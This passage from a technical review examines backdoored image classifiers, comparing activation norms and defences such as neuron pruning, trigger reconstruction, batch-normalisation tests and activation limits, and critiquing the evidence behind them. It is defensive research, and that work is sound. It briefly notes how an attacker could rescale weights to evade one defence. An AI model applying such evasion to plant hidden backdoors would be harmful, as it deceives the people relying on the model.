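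For the dormant channel, all three norms go from 0 to 6. The channel has no background activity to mask the trigger's effect, so the L-infinity norm has no advantage there. It does have an advantage when an experimenter compares the highest channel norm in a layer. Suppose a layer consists of the channel (10, 10, 10, 10), which ignores the trigger, and a dormant channel that goes to (0, 0, 0, 20). The highest L1 norm in the layer is 40 with or without the trigger, and the highest L2 norm is 20 both times. Only the highest L-infinity norm changes, from 10 to 20. A jump in a layer's highest L-infinity norm can therefore come from either a dormant neuron that starts responding or an active neuron that develops a local peak.

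### Activation norms in a traffic-sign network

In *Defending against Backdoor Attack on Deep Neural Networks*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2019) compared the three norms on a real backdoor. They trained AlexNet, an early convolutional classifier, on 43 classes of German traffic signs, with a small square as the trigger. They also reconstructed the trigger from the network, because a defender would not have the original. The reconstructed trigger for the attacker's target label looked very similar to the real one.

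They first compared this network with a clean one using Grad-CAM, which draws a heat map of the image regions that contribute to a given label. In the clean network, adding the original trigger, the synthetic one or both barely changed the heat map. In the backdoored network, the heat map for the target label concentrated on the trigger.

The norms were computed for the last convolutional layer of the backdoored network, which has 128 neurons. A picture of all 128 activation maps shows that the trigger clearly activates some neurons. Histograms compare the L1, L2 and L-infinity norms for clean images and for images with the original trigger, the synthetic trigger and both. The highest value rose with every trigger and under every norm, and it rose most under the L-infinity norm.

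This fits what the arithmetic predicts for a small square, but it is limited evidence about individual neurons. A histogram pools the neurons, so it doesn't show whether those with high values on poisoned images were silent on clean ones, and its highest value may come from a single neuron on a single image. The clean network appears only in the heat maps, and we don't know how much its norms would have risen with the same square in the picture.

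Xu and colleagues then pruned neurons whose response to the trigger had a high L-infinity norm. They started with a threshold of about 32.3, the highest value that any clean image produced, and lowered it step by step.

| Pruning threshold | Clean accuracy | Attack success, original trigger | Attack success, synthetic trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| No pruning | 96.91% | 81.61% | 74.36% |
| 7 | 95.21% | 48.42% | 40.87% |
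| 6 | 91.38% | 42.99% | 35.90% |

Pruning at a threshold of 7 reduced attack success by about two fifths and clean accuracy by 1.7 percentage points. This is some evidence that the backdoor depends on the pruned neurons, but almost half of the poisoned images still got the attacker's label. At the start of the procedure, with a threshold near 32, pruning can remove only neurons whose response to the trigger exceeds everything seen on clean images. Attack success was still high at that point, so the most extreme neurons evidently did not carry the backdoor alone.

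Xu and colleagues say that pruning by the L-infinity norm is more effective than pruning by the L1 or L2 norm. But they report pruning results only for L-infinity, so the claim relies on the histograms. A norm that separates clean from poisoned images well may not be the best one for choosing which neurons to remove.

### Pruning loud neurons and pruning quiet ones

Fine-pruning removes the neurons that respond least to clean images, while L-infinity pruning removes those that respond most to images with a trigger. The two rules can choose very different neurons. In the made-up cases below, L-infinity pruning removes every neuron whose peak activation with the trigger is above 7, and fine-pruning removes every neuron that is silent on clean images.

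| Neuron | Peak on clean → poisoned images | Pruned for a high peak with the trigger | Pruned for silence on clean images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dormant, strong response | 0 → 20 | yes | yes |
| Dormant, weak response | 0 → 4 | no | yes |
| Idle | 0 → 0 | no | yes |
| Active, stronger with trigger | 5 → 25 | yes | no |
| Ordinary feature | 15 → 15 | yes | no |

Only neurons that are both dormant and strongly activated fall under both rules. L-infinity pruning can reach a backdoor in neurons that clean images also activate, such as the one Veldanda and Garg produced by retraining the sunglasses network. But it also removes ordinary features, because it selects neurons by the size of their response and not by how much that response changes between clean and poisoned inputs. In the traffic-sign network, the useful thresholds of 6 and 7 were far below the clean maximum of 32.3, so the pruned neurons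 very likely included some that clean images activate strongly. This may be why clean accuracy fell by almost 4 more points when the threshold was lowered from 7 to 6.

Ranking neurons by how much their activation increases from clean to poisoned images would leave the ordinary feature unpruned and still identify the neuron that goes from 5 to 25. Like L-infinity pruning, this method requires the trigger or a good reconstruction of it, while fine-pruning requires neither.

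### Controls

A neuron may respond strongly to poisoned images for reasons unrelated to a backdoor, and a careful comparison has to rule these out.

**The same trigger in a clean network.** Any image classifier reacts to a bright square that covers part of a traffic sign. If a network trained without poisoned examples reacts just as strongly, the change is an ordinary response to a new object in the picture. Tajalli and colleagues build this control into their measurements. For each channel of the last convolutional layer, they compute

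R = TAC in the backdoored network / TAC in a clean network

with the same images and the same trigger. A ratio near 1 means that the backdoor adds little.

The control seems to matter most for triggers that alter the whole image, such as the style filter used by the DFST attack. On CIFAR-10, DFST's highest TAC in the last convolutional layer was 6.41, against 3.90 for a BadNets patch, so DFST looks more conspicuous. Tajalli and colleagues also give a score that multiplies R by a second factor and averages over the channels. By this score, BadNets is far more conspicuous, at 16.2 against 3.70 for DFST. The averaging and the second factor may account for part of the reversal, but one would expect a reversal if a clean network also reacts strongly to the filter.

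A ratio for each channel can be unreliable when the two networks were trained separately, because channel 40 may not detect the same feature in both, even if they started from the same random weights. It is safer to compare the two networks' overall distributions of TAC values and check whether the backdoored network has outliers that the clean one lacks.

A neuron that responds to the trigger might respond to any small object with sharp edges. A clean network may have no similar neuron, so it can't show whether this is the case. To check, the experimenter replaces the trigger with a patch of the same size, position and contrast but a different pattern, and confirms that the backdoored network still gives the correct label. If the neuron's activation goes from 0 to 9 with the trigger and from 0 to 8 with the harmless patch, it detects patches in general, and some other part of the network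 must distinguish the trigger. If it reaches only 0.5 with the harmless patch, its response is specific to the trigger. Xu and colleagues report no such test for their histograms, so a different square might have produced the same jump.

**Scaling across layers and networks.** Raw activations have no common scale across layers or networks. A feature map with more positions tends to have larger L1 and L2 norms, and some layers produce larger values than others. In a ReLU network, even the size of a single neuron's activation is partly arbitrary. Multiplying the neuron's incoming weights and bias by 10 and dividing its outgoing weights by 10 makes its activation and TAC ten times larger without changing the network's outputs.

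DFBA, an attack that writes a backdoor directly into the weights, succeeded on 100% of poisoned CIFAR-10 images in both a ResNet-18 and a VGG16, two convolutional classifiers. However, its TAC was 413 in the ResNet-18 and 5.67 in the VGG16. A list of the highest raw TAC values across several layers or networks may therefore mostly reflect the scale of their activations.

The usual way to remove the arbitrary scale is to compare each neuron with others in its layer, for example by counting how many standard deviations it lies above the layer's average. Zheng and colleagues set their pruning threshold at three standard deviations on CIFAR-10, though they apply it to their weight-based estimate and not to TAC itself. Dividing by a neuron's own clean activation would also remove the scale, but for a dormant neuron that means dividing by a number close to zero.

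TAC also changes when the same network is trained again with a different random seed. Tajalli and colleagues trained networks on CIFAR-10 under four attacks, with five seeds for each attack, and TAC typically varied by about 17% between seeds. If each attack is run with only one seed, a difference of that size is weak evidence that the attacks differ.

TAC also varies with the strength of the backdoor. With very few poisoned examples, BppAttack succeeded on only 1% of images from another data set, and its TAC there was just 0.39. A low TAC can mean either that the backdoor is well hidden or that there is hardly any backdoor, and only the attack success rate distinguishes the two cases.

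A higher TAC does not always mean a stronger attack. *Reliable Poisoned Sample Detection against Backdoor Attacks Enhanced by Sharpness Aware Minimization* (2024) averages the highest TAC values in a network to measure the strength of its backdoor. In a regression, this measure accounted for about half of the variation in how well detection methods worked (R² = 0.51). But when Tajalli and colleagues cut the share of poisoned training examples for BadNets on CIFAR-10 from 5% to 0.3%, the highest TAC rose from 3.90 to 8.03, although the attack succeeded every time in both networks. TAC also rose on their three other data sets.

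Tajalli and colleagues warn that a neuron with a high TAC may not affect the final prediction, because later layers may not use its output. The second factor in their pruning score is meant to measure the neuron's influence on the prediction. Zheng and colleagues introduced this factor, which is an upper bound, computed from the weights, on how strongly a channel can react to changes in the image. The bound depends only on the layers up to that channel, so it is a doubtful measure of influence on the output.

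Setting the top-ranked neurons to zero tests their influence directly. Doing the same to an equal number of randomly chosen neurons from the same layer shows how much of the effect is general damage. If a neuron is active on clean images, setting it to its value on the clean copy of the image is better than setting it to zero, because this removes only the trigger's contribution. For a dormant neuron, the two methods have the same effect. The arbitrary scale of activations doesn't affect this test, because a neuron set to zero contributes nothing however large its outgoing weights are.

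## Finding backdoored neurons without knowing the trigger

TAC would be a natural way to choose neurons for pruning, but computing it requires poisoned inputs. Someone who has downloaded a suspicious network usually has only the network and perhaps a few hundred clean images. Defenders therefore rank neurons by another quantity that they can compute and expect to be unusual for backdoored neurons. Fine-pruning selects neurons with low activation on clean inputs, which fails when clean inputs also activate the backdoored neurons. Later methods make other assumptions about how backdoors work and select the wrong neurons when those assumptions are false.

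### Reconstructing the trigger

A defender can try to rebuild the trigger from the network and use it in place of the real one when comparing activations. *Neural Cleanse* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2019) looks for the smallest change that sends every image to a given label. If a small sticker sends every image to the attacker's label, the smallest change for that label can't be larger than the sticker. For any other label, it should be much larger.

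They describe a candidate trigger by a pattern Δ and a mask m with values between 0 and 1. At every pixel, adding the trigger to an image x gives

x′ = (1 − m) · x + m · Δ

so the pattern replaces the pixel where m is 1 and leaves it alone where m is 0. For each label y, gradient descent searches for the m and Δ that minimise

L(F(x′), y) + λ · ‖m‖₁

over a set of clean images. The first term is small when the network answers y, and the second keeps the mask small. Wang and colleagues then compare the mask sizes of all labels and compute an anomaly index for each:

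|size − median size| / (1.4826 · MAD)

MAD is the median distance of the mask sizes from their median. A label is suspicious if its mask is unusually small and its index is above 2. The highest index was above 3 in all six backdoored networks tested and below 2 in the clean versions. In a face-recognition network with 1,283 labels, the method also flagged 23 labels that had no backdoor. Checking every label in that network took about five hours.

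To rank neurons in the second-to-last layer, Wang and colleagues add the reconstructed trigger to clean images and measure how much each neuron's activation rises. The table gives the average activation of the top 1% of neurons.

| Network | Clean images | Reconstructed trigger | Real trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 1.19 | 4.20 | 4.74 |
| German traffic signs | 42.86 | 270.11 | 304.05 |
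| Faces (YouTube) | 137.21 | 1003.56 | 1172.29 |
| Faces (PubFig) | 5.38 | 19.28 | 25.88 |
| Faces, Trojan attack with a square | 2.14 | 8.10 | 17.11 |
| Faces, Trojan attack with a watermark | 1.20 | 6.93 | 13.97 |

The real trigger makes these neurons 4 to 12 times as active as they are on clean images, which supports the claim that it activates them strongly. The evidence that they are dormant on clean images is weaker, because their average activation there is still 9% to 25% of what it is with the real trigger.

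When Wang and colleagues kept only the top 1% of neurons and set the rest of the layer to zero, the attack still worked. But when they pruned the traffic-sign network from the top of the ranking, they had to remove about 30% of the layer to bring attack success close to zero, which lowered clean accuracy by 5 points. A few neurons are therefore enough for this backdoor to work, but removing them doesn't disable it, because it can also work through lower-ranked neurons. Duplication like this makes single-neuron tests misleading. The choice of layer also matters, since pruning at most 8% of the neurons in the last convolutional layer brought attack success below 1% in all four networks that weren't backdoored with the Trojan attack.

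In a Trojan attack, the attacker chooses a trigger that strongly activates particular neurons, then retrains the network with it. For the square trigger, the reconstructed trigger appeared in a different part of the image and was less than a tenth of the original's size. Pruning 30% of the neurons reduced the reconstructed trigger's success rate to 10.1%, but the real trigger still worked 87.3% of the time. A defender can test only the reconstructed trigger, so they would wrongly conclude that the backdoor was almost gone. A single mask and pattern also cannot describe triggers that change from image to image or warp the whole picture.

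### Sensitivity to changes in a neuron's weights

Instead of searching for an image change that sets off the backdoor, Wu and Wang (2021), in *Adversarial Neuron Pruning Purifies Backdoored Deep Models*, change the neurons themselves. They multiply each neuron's weights by 1 + δ and its bias by 1 + ξ:

a = φ((1 + δ)wx + (1 + ξ)b)

Gradient ascent adjusts δ and ξ for all neurons at once to maximize the error on clean images, keeping both between −ε and ε. At the same ε, two backdoored CIFAR-10 networks made more errors than a clean one. Most of their wrong answers were the attacker's label, although none of the images contained a trigger.

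Wu and Wang attribute this to dormancy, since a small change to the weights can activate a neuron that is silent on clean images. Suppose a neuron has a bias of −1 and a weighted sum of 0.5 on a plain stop sign, so it outputs zero. With ε = 0.4, their total can reach 1.4 × 0.5 − 0.6 × 1 = 0.1, which activates the neuron. But if the weighted sum and the bias are both negative, no ε below 1 can make their total positive, and the neuron stays silent unless changes in earlier layers alter its inputs. By this argument, the method should find barely dormant neurons more easily than deeply dormant ones.

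To decide what to prune, they give each neuron a mask value m between 0 and 1, multiply its weights by m, and minimise

α · L(m) + (1 − α) · max L(m + δ, ξ)

Here L(m) is the error on clean images with the masked weights, and the second term is the error under the worst permitted changes. All mask values start at 1. They end up near 0 for neurons that contribute little to clean accuracy but cause large errors when changed. The method prunes neurons with mask values below 0.2.

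A ResNet-18 has 4,810 neurons but 11 million weights, so there are few enough mask values to fit with 500 images (1% of the CIFAR-10 training set). Across six attacks, pruning reduced the attack success rate by an average of 96 percentage points, and the rate fell below 1% for five of them. Clean accuracy fell by 1.5 points without fine-tuning.

Results from a small digit classifier are stronger evidence that a backdoor can depend on few neurons. Removing two neurons from its second layer cut attack success to 0.43% and left clean accuracy at 99.04%. When Wu and Wang instead removed 150 neurons from the fully connected layer, attack success was still 4.42% and clean accuracy fell to 92.48%.

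The method can go wrong because some neurons unrelated to the backdoor are also sensitive, and a more thorough search makes more of them look suspicious. Against the Blended trigger with ε = 0.4, the method pruned 233 neurons and left attack success at 0.46% when the search used one step, but pruned 296 and left attack success at 31.34% when it used ten. With ε = 0.1, going from one step to ten instead reduced attack success from 65.19% to 0.90%. A defender who can't measure attack success can't directly tell which setting is right. Wu and Wang suggest tuning the weighting α on a known attack, and the value they found for BadNets also worked for Blended.

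### Weights and stored statistics

Channel Lipschitzness Pruning, from the 2022 paper that introduced TAC, requires no data at all. It relies on the Lipschitz constant of a channel F, the smallest number K for which

‖F(x) − F(x′)‖ ≤ K · ‖x − x′‖

holds for every pair of inputs. If x′ is the poisoned copy of x, the left side is the quantity that TAC averages over images. A channel that responds strongly to a small trigger must therefore have a large K. Computing K exactly is hard in a deep network, but the weights give an upper bound, and the method prunes channels whose bound is far above the average for their layer.

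Under the inequality, a large K allows a channel to respond strongly to some change in the image, but that change may have nothing to do with the trigger. Iwahana and colleagues ran the method with its published threshold on a CIFAR-10 network they had backdoored with WaNet, an attack that slightly warps the image. Clean accuracy fell from 93.4% to 10.2%, while attack success stayed at 100%. With ten classes, a network that gives every image the attacker's label would get about these scores. The method worked much better against Lira, an attack with a learned, nearly invisible trigger, with 3.9% attack success and 88.6% clean accuracy.

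An attacker could also exploit the arbitrary scale of activations in ReLU networks by shrinking a backdoored neuron's incoming weights and enlarging its outgoing weights to compensate. This would lower that neuron's own bound without weakening the backdoor.

In a second 2022 paper, *Pre-activation Distributions Expose Backdoor Neurons*, Zheng, Tang and colleagues compared the values neurons compute before the ReLU on clean and poisoned images. For most neurons, these pre-activations had nearly the same distribution on both, but for backdoored neurons, the two kinds of image formed separate peaks. The team counts a neuron as backdoored if removing it alone makes the network noticeably less likely to give poisoned images the attacker's label. They explicitly assume that at least one neuron meets this definition, which might not be true in a network with many redundant neurons.

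A defender who has the poisoned training set can look directly for the two peaks in a backdoored neuron's pre-activations. The defender can rescale every neuron's pre-activations to the same variance, then treat unusually low entropy, a measure of uncertainty, as a sign of two peaks. This works because the normal distribution, which has one peak, has the highest entropy for a given variance.

With only clean images, a defender can use batch normalisation, a common type of layer that rescales each channel by its mean and standard deviation. The layer stores running averages of these values during training. If some of the training images were poisoned, the stored mean μ̂ and standard deviation σ̂ describe a mixture of clean and poisoned data. The defender computes μ and σ on clean images and measures the mismatch with the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two distributions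 differ:

D = ln(σ̂/σ) + (σ² + (μ − μ̂)²) / (2σ̂²) − 1/2

D is zero if the stored and measured values agree. Suppose a neuron has mean 0 and variance 1 on clean images, and mean 5 and variance 1 on poisoned ones. If 10% of the training images were poisoned, the stored mean is 0.5, the stored variance is 3.25, and D is about 0.28. If only 1% were poisoned, D drops to about 0.012, so the signal is more than 20 times weaker.

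Unlike fine-pruning, this test doesn't require the neuron to be dormant on clean inputs. It can also detect a neuron whose average rises from 4 to 8, or one that the trigger silences, because both leave a mismatch in the stored values.

With 500 clean CIFAR-10 images, Zheng and colleagues reduced the success rates of seven attacks to between 0.6% and 7%, and clean accuracy never fell by more than one percentage point. Ten images were enough for three of the attacks. The procedure took 0.39 seconds, compared with about 26 seconds for Adversarial Neuron Pruning on the same data.

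The hardest case was Refool, whose trigger imitates a reflection in glass. It needed more clean images than the other attacks, and on Tiny ImageNet, a larger data set with 200 classes, it succeeded 23.8% of the time after pruning. Zheng and colleagues suggest that clean and poisoned images may produce more similar values under this attack. The test also depends on stored statistics that the attacker hasn't altered. Someone who supplies a finished network could recompute them on clean images, or write the backdoor into the weights without poisoned training data. Zheng and colleagues didn't test attacks that modify the weights directly.

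### Unlearning the clean task

Another approach is to damage a network's ability to handle clean images and see which neurons stand out. Li, Lyu and colleagues (2023), in *Reconstructive Neuron Pruning for Backdoor Defense*, use three steps:

1. Change the weights to increase the error on a few clean images, until the network does no better than guessing.
2. Freeze the damaged weights and give each channel a mask value, starting at 1. Adjust only these values, between 0 and 1, to reduce the error on the same images.
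3. Return to the original network and prune the channels whose mask values ended near 0.

Li and colleagues argue that the first step mostly damages neurons that serve the clean task and leaves the backdoored ones intact. The repair has only one adjustable number per channel, too few to restore every weight, so they argue that it has to reuse the backdoored neurons. This doesn't clearly explain why the reused neurons should end up with low mask values. They also observe that the damaged network tends to give clean images the attacker's label, which suggests a simpler explanation. Turning down the channels that produce this label would quickly reduce the error.

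They also show that if the second step can adjust every weight, it largely reverses the damage from the first step and the backdoor remains.

With 500 clean images, Reconstructive Neuron Pruning reduced the average success rate of 12 attacks on CIFAR-10 from 96.3% to 5.0%, while clean accuracy fell by 1.4 points. In the same tests, the average success rate was 14.3% after Adversarial Neuron Pruning and 56.5% after fine-pruning. The gap between Reconstructive and Adversarial Neuron Pruning was largest for FC, a "feature collision" attack that makes backdoor features resemble those of clean images. Its success rate was 1.8% after Reconstructive Neuron Pruning and 74.8% after Adversarial Neuron Pruning.

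Pruning results support the claim that few neurons carry a backdoor. Li and colleagues removed 41 neurons from a ResNet-18 for BadNets, 28 for Blended and 155 for FC, which is at most about 3% of the network. But these counts depend on the pruning method and its settings as well as on the backdoor. For Blended, Adversarial Neuron Pruning removed 42 neurons in Li and colleagues' tests and 233 in Wu and Wang's, and attack success was about 0.5% in both.

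More clean data can make the method worse. When Li and colleagues raised the share of training images used for unlearning from 1% to 10%, clean accuracy after pruning fell from nearly 90% to below 30% for two attacks whose triggers cover the whole image. The method also works less well when at most 1% of the training data is poisoned, because the backdoor is then harder to separate from clean features.

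*Unveiling and Mitigating Backdoor Vulnerabilities based on Unlearning Weight Changes and Backdoor Activeness*, by Weilin Lin and colleagues (2024), also begins by unlearning clean images. According to Iwahana and colleagues, it then treats the neurons whose weights change most as the backdoored ones, which is almost the opposite conclusion. When Iwahana and colleagues reran the method, they took the 15% of neurons with the largest change, set 70% of the most-changed weights in them to zero, and fine-tuned the network.

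The two assumptions may each be right for different networks. Unlearning can increase the error on clean images by weakening the features that identify them, which would mostly change neurons used for the clean task. It can also increase the error by strengthening the route to the attacker's label, which would mostly change backdoored neurons. Damaged networks tend to output the attacker's label, which suggests that the backdoor route plays some part.

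The rerun does not fairly test the 2024 method, because Iwahana and colleagues replaced its specialised fine-tuning with ordinary fine-tuning after the original step sharply reduced accuracy. On CIFAR-10, their version cut a Trojan attack's success rate to 3.6% but left BadNets at 91.4%, with clean accuracy down to 29.2%.

### Reconstructing TAC in the last hidden layer

Iwahana and colleagues try to estimate TAC itself, but only in the layer just before the final classification. The trigger's effects in earlier layers must pass through this layer to affect the prediction. After this layer the network is linear, so for an image with activations h, the score for class k is wₖ · h plus a bias. The network predicts the class with the highest score.

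They look for the smallest shift s that, added to the activations of every clean image, sends all of them to class k. Leaving out the biases, as they do, the problem is to minimise

½‖s‖²

subject to

(wₖ − wⱼ) · (hᵢ + s) ≥ 0 for every other class j and every image i

This is a convex quadratic program, which standard software can solve reliably. For each class j, only the image that is hardest to move matters, so the conditions reduce to

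(wₖ − wⱼ) · s ≥ mⱼ, where mⱼ is the largest value of −(wₖ − wⱼ) · hᵢ over all images

With 2,500 CIFAR-10 images and ten classes, the number of conditions falls from 22,500 to nine. A solution exists if the differences wₖ − wⱼ are linearly independent and the layer has at least as many neurons as there are classes. The solution is a weighted sum of these differences, with no negative weights.

A small example shows why the shift can reveal a backdoor. Suppose a layer has one neuron for features of speed-limit signs, one for features of stop signs, and one that responds only to the trigger. The weights for "speed limit" are (1, 0, 3) and those for "stop" are (0, 1, 0), so their difference is (1, −1, 3). The hardest clean image has activations (1, 4, 0), and "stop" leads by 3. The smallest shift that removes this lead is

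s = 3/11 · (1, −1, 3) ≈ (0.27, −0.27, 0.82)

with a length of 0.90. Its largest entry belongs to the trigger neuron, even though that neuron is silent on the clean image. Without the trigger neuron, the smallest shift would be (1.5, −1.5), with a length of 2.12. The backdoor has made "speed limit" easier to reach.

In a network with ten classes, a neuron like this helps to satisfy all nine conditions when k is the attacker's class, but not when k is another class. Iwahana and colleagues therefore compute a shift for every class and look for an unusually short one. They standardise the lengths:

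zₖ = (‖sₖ‖ − average length) / standard deviation

and flag a class if z is below −2 for CIFAR-10 and GTSRB, the German traffic signs, or below −3.5 for Tiny ImageNet. They tested six attacks on each data set, and the attacker's class had the lowest z in all 18 networks.

| Data set | Lowest z, clean network | Attacker's class, six attacks |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | −1.48 | −2.35 to −2.92 |
| GTSRB | −1.52 | −2.66 to −4.65 |
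| Tiny ImageNet | −2.45 | −4.18 to −6.85 |

The separation is clear, but a defender has to choose the threshold for each data set. A threshold of −2 would falsely flag a class in the clean Tiny ImageNet network.

The test also assumes a single poisoned class. If two of ten classes have equally short shifts and the other eight have equal longer ones, both short shifts get a z-score of exactly −2. Any variation among the other eight moves those scores closer to zero, so a threshold of −2 would miss both classes. Iwahana and colleagues leave networks with several poisoned classes to future work.

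To check the estimate, they used the real trigger to compute true TAC and plotted it against the shift for the attacker's class in a CIFAR-10 network. The two look strongly correlated, but the paper gives no coefficient. They also measured how many of the neurons with the highest true TAC each method ranked near the top. The shift did well on all three data sets. Reconstructive Neuron Pruning did well on CIFAR-10 and GTSRB but poorly on Tiny ImageNet.

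They also support the method with a less convincing argument, that TAC in this layer must be small because attackers keep triggers small. But a small change to an image can produce a large change inside the network, which is why some neurons' TAC stands out. In the example above, a trigger might raise the third neuron from 0 to 10 and leave the others unchanged. The shift would point in a similar direction to this change, with a cosine similarity of about 0.9, but would be far too short. That makes it better suited to ranking neurons than to estimating how strongly they respond.

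Pruning by this ranking worked poorly. On CIFAR-10, where the shift matched true TAC well, pruning at a ratio of 20% left average attack success at 46%. Fine-tuning the pruned network on clean data then raised BadNets attack success from 37.7% to 100%. On Tiny ImageNet, however, pruning and fine-tuning together reduced average attack success to 0.17%. The CIFAR-10 result may be due to redundancy, as in the networks that Wang and colleagues pruned. Earlier layers also still detect the trigger after pruning, so fine-tuning may reconnect them to the attacker's label.

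Iwahana and colleagues therefore use the shift for fine-tuning instead. They train the network to give each clean image its correct label from both the original activations h and the shifted activations h + s. With 5% of the training data, this reduced average attack success to 2.4% on CIFAR-10, 2.4% on GTSRB and 0.4% on Tiny ImageNet.

Knowing the attacker's class mattered less than one might expect. Using the shift of a randomly chosen class at each training step instead gave an attack success rate of 4.7% on CIFAR-10 and lowered clean accuracy by a further 1.6 points. Much of the benefit apparently comes from training the network to tolerate shifts in general.

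### Comparison with fine-tuning methods that locate no neurons

Iwahana and colleagues also compared their method with five that select neurons and three that fine-tune the whole network without locating specific neurons. Of these three, FT-SAM, by Zhu and colleagues, fine-tunes the network towards weights that keep its error low even when they change slightly. SAU trains the network against small image changes designed to cause errors, and feature shift tuning changes how the network represents images. Each cell in the table gives average attack success and clean accuracy over six attacks, in per cent.

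| Method | CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | GTSRB, ResNet-18 | CIFAR-10, ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 99.7 / 93.7 | 99.0 / 94.2 | 99.5 / 92.2 |
| Fine-pruning | 19.6 / 93.5 | 65.4 / 94.8 | 13.6 / 91.4 |
| Channel Lipschitzness Pruning | 29.3 / 75.7 | 52.0 / 80.8 | 9.8 / 50.4 |
| Adversarial Neuron Pruning | 49.3 / 89.9 | 59.4 / 84.2 | 25.0 / 33.8 |
| Reconstructive Neuron Pruning | 62.7 / 93.6 | 14.5 / 87.6 | 41.0 / 57.6 |
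| Unlearning weight changes (2024), modified | 47.4 / 79.8 | 75.0 / 93.2 | 27.5 / 81.3 |
| FT-SAM | 2.0 / 92.9 | 34.1 / 94.6 | 6.5 / 90.3 |
| SAU | 1.1 / 90.0 | 0.1 / 92.9 | 2.6 / 88.2 |
| Feature shift tuning | 39.9 / 93.4 | 35.5 / 89.7 | 21.5 / 91.6 |
| TAC reconstruction with fine-tuning | 2.4 / 92.2 | 2.4 / 93.9 | 1.7 / 89.4 |

The five neuron-selection methods are unreliable here, since each left at least one CIFAR-10 attack on ResNet-18 with a success rate above 93%. SAU left attack success rates of at most 9% across the three settings, and TAC reconstruction at most 11%. Retraining without locating neurons does not always work, though, as feature shift tuning left average success rates of 20% to 40%.

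Other research groups got very different results for the same methods. For the Blended attack on a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, attack success after Adversarial Neuron Pruning was 0.46% in tests by Wu and Wang, 0.50% in those by Li and colleagues, 5.0% in those by Zheng and colleagues and 91.1% in those by Iwahana and colleagues. After Reconstructive Neuron Pruning, it was 0.33% in the method's own paper but 89.1% in Iwahana and colleagues' tests. Fine-pruning did better in their tests, leaving attack success at 14%, compared with between 65% and 91% in the three earlier papers.

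Differences in set-up probably explain part of this. For example, Wu and Wang blended random noise into the images, while Iwahana and colleagues used a picture of Hello Kitty. For fine-pruning, Iwahana and colleagues set the pruning ratio to only 20% and then fine-tuned for 50 passes over 5% of the training data. Liu and colleagues had to prune a far larger share before attack success fell, so the new fine-pruning results may mostly measure the effect of fine-tuning.

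The choice of settings somewhat favours the new method. Iwahana and colleagues chose the weight of the shifted images in the training error separately for each data set. For GTSRB they set it to 2.0 because lower values didn't reduce attack success in some cases, but a real defender couldn't have measured attack success.

Neuron selection still has an advantage when clean data are scarce. Channel Lipschitzness Pruning requires no clean data, and the batch-normalisation test worked with ten images against some attacks. When Iwahana and colleagues had only 1% of the GTSRB training data, their fine-tuning removed the backdoors but reduced average clean accuracy from 94.2% to 70.2%.

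SAU can change every weight in the network, so it could remove a backdoor whether the backdoor depends on a handful of neurons or thousands. Its success is therefore not evidence against the claim that backdoors depend on few neurons.

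## How widely the pattern holds across attacks and networks

The first studies of backdoored neurons covered a few networks with simple triggers, such as sunglasses or a sticker. In *UNIT*, Cheng, Shen and colleagues (2024) looked for the pattern under eleven attacks. Some of these attacks use a small patch as the trigger, while others apply a filter to the whole picture, warp it slightly or imitate a reflection in glass.

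The researchers trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 for each attack, plus one network without a backdoor. In the twelfth layer of each network, they selected the 1% of neurons most important for poisoned images using SHAP, a method that divides the credit for a prediction among the parts that produced it. They then recorded these neurons' activations on 1,000 clean and 1,000 poisoned images and plotted the results using principal component analysis, which compresses many numbers into a few.

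In the backdoored networks, the selected neurons were much more active on poisoned images than on clean ones, with clearly different activation distributions. The network without a backdoor has no trigger, so the researchers tested it with the BadNets patch and found that its activation distributions on patched and clean images were indistinguishable.

### How the choice of neurons affects the result

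Some difference between the distributions was likely from the start, because the neurons were chosen for their importance on poisoned images. The trigger changes a backdoored network's output, and the neurons rated most important for the new output are probably among those whose activation changed. The result shows that strongly responding neurons exist under all eleven attacks, but not that they are few. If the trigger strongly activates 30 of a layer's 100 neurons, the top 1% can look the same as if it activates only one.

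The direction of the change is more informative, because a trigger could also silence neurons. But Shap may miss silenced neurons, depending on the baseline it compares activations with. If the baseline is zero, a neuron that the trigger silences gets an attribution of zero and never enters the top 1%.

The plots also can't show whether the neurons are dormant on clean images. Principal component analysis subtracts each neuron's average and then combines the neurons, so no point in the plot represents zero activation. Cheng and colleagues say that backdoored neurons may also help process clean images.

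The control with the clean network covers only one of the eleven triggers, and not the filters, for which such a control matters most.

### Limiting how active a neuron can be

Cheng and colleagues turned the observation into a defence that leaves every neuron in place but caps its activation:

â = min(a, σ)

Each neuron has its own limit σ, which starts at its average activation on clean images plus four standard deviations. Gradient descent then tightens all the limits together by minimising

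L(σ) + α · ‖σ‖₁

where L(σ) is the error on clean images with the limits in place. The second term rewards low limits. After each step, the procedure checks accuracy on clean images that it has set aside. If accuracy has fallen by more than 2 percentage points, it halves α, and otherwise it doubles it. The defence needs 5% of the clean training data, 50 steps and about 20 seconds.

If a neuron is dormant on clean images, its activation limit can drop to zero without any loss of accuracy, which has the same effect as pruning it. If clean images also activate the neuron, the limit can stay near the top of the neuron's useful range. The neuron then keeps its ordinary function, which pruning would remove, but can't respond unusually strongly to a trigger.

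The table gives attack success rates, in per cent, for some of the 14 attacks in the main comparison. IA generates a different trigger for each image, SIG adds stripes, and Adap-Blend is designed to make poisoned images resemble clean ones inside the network.

| Attack | No defence | Fine-pruning | Adversarial Neuron Pruning | Activation limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 100.0 | 3.5 | 3.3 | 0.8 |
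| SIG | 99.8 | 1.0 | 36.8 | 1.7 |
| WaNet | 99.8 | 1.5 | 0.6 | 2.4 |
| IA | 98.0 | 82.2 | 5.5 | 1.0 |
| Reflection | 99.3 | 84.5 | 93.3 | 6.6 |
| Adap-Blend | 82.8 | 31.4 | 69.5 | 15.0 |
| Average of all 14 | 98.4 | 20.2 | 27.3 | 3.2 |

Average clean accuracy fell from 94.3% to 91.8%. Applying the limits to a network without a backdoor would lower accuracy by 0.3 to 2.8 points, depending on the network and data set. The method also worked on a vision transformer, a network built from attention layers, where it cut the success rate of a BadNets attack from 100% to 5.8% and lowered clean accuracy by 3.2 points.

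An upper limit can only lower a neuron's activation, so if it removes a backdoor, the backdoor must have needed some activations above the limit. This supports the high-activation claim. But the tightened limits may lie well inside the range that clean images produce, so those activations weren't necessarily abnormal.

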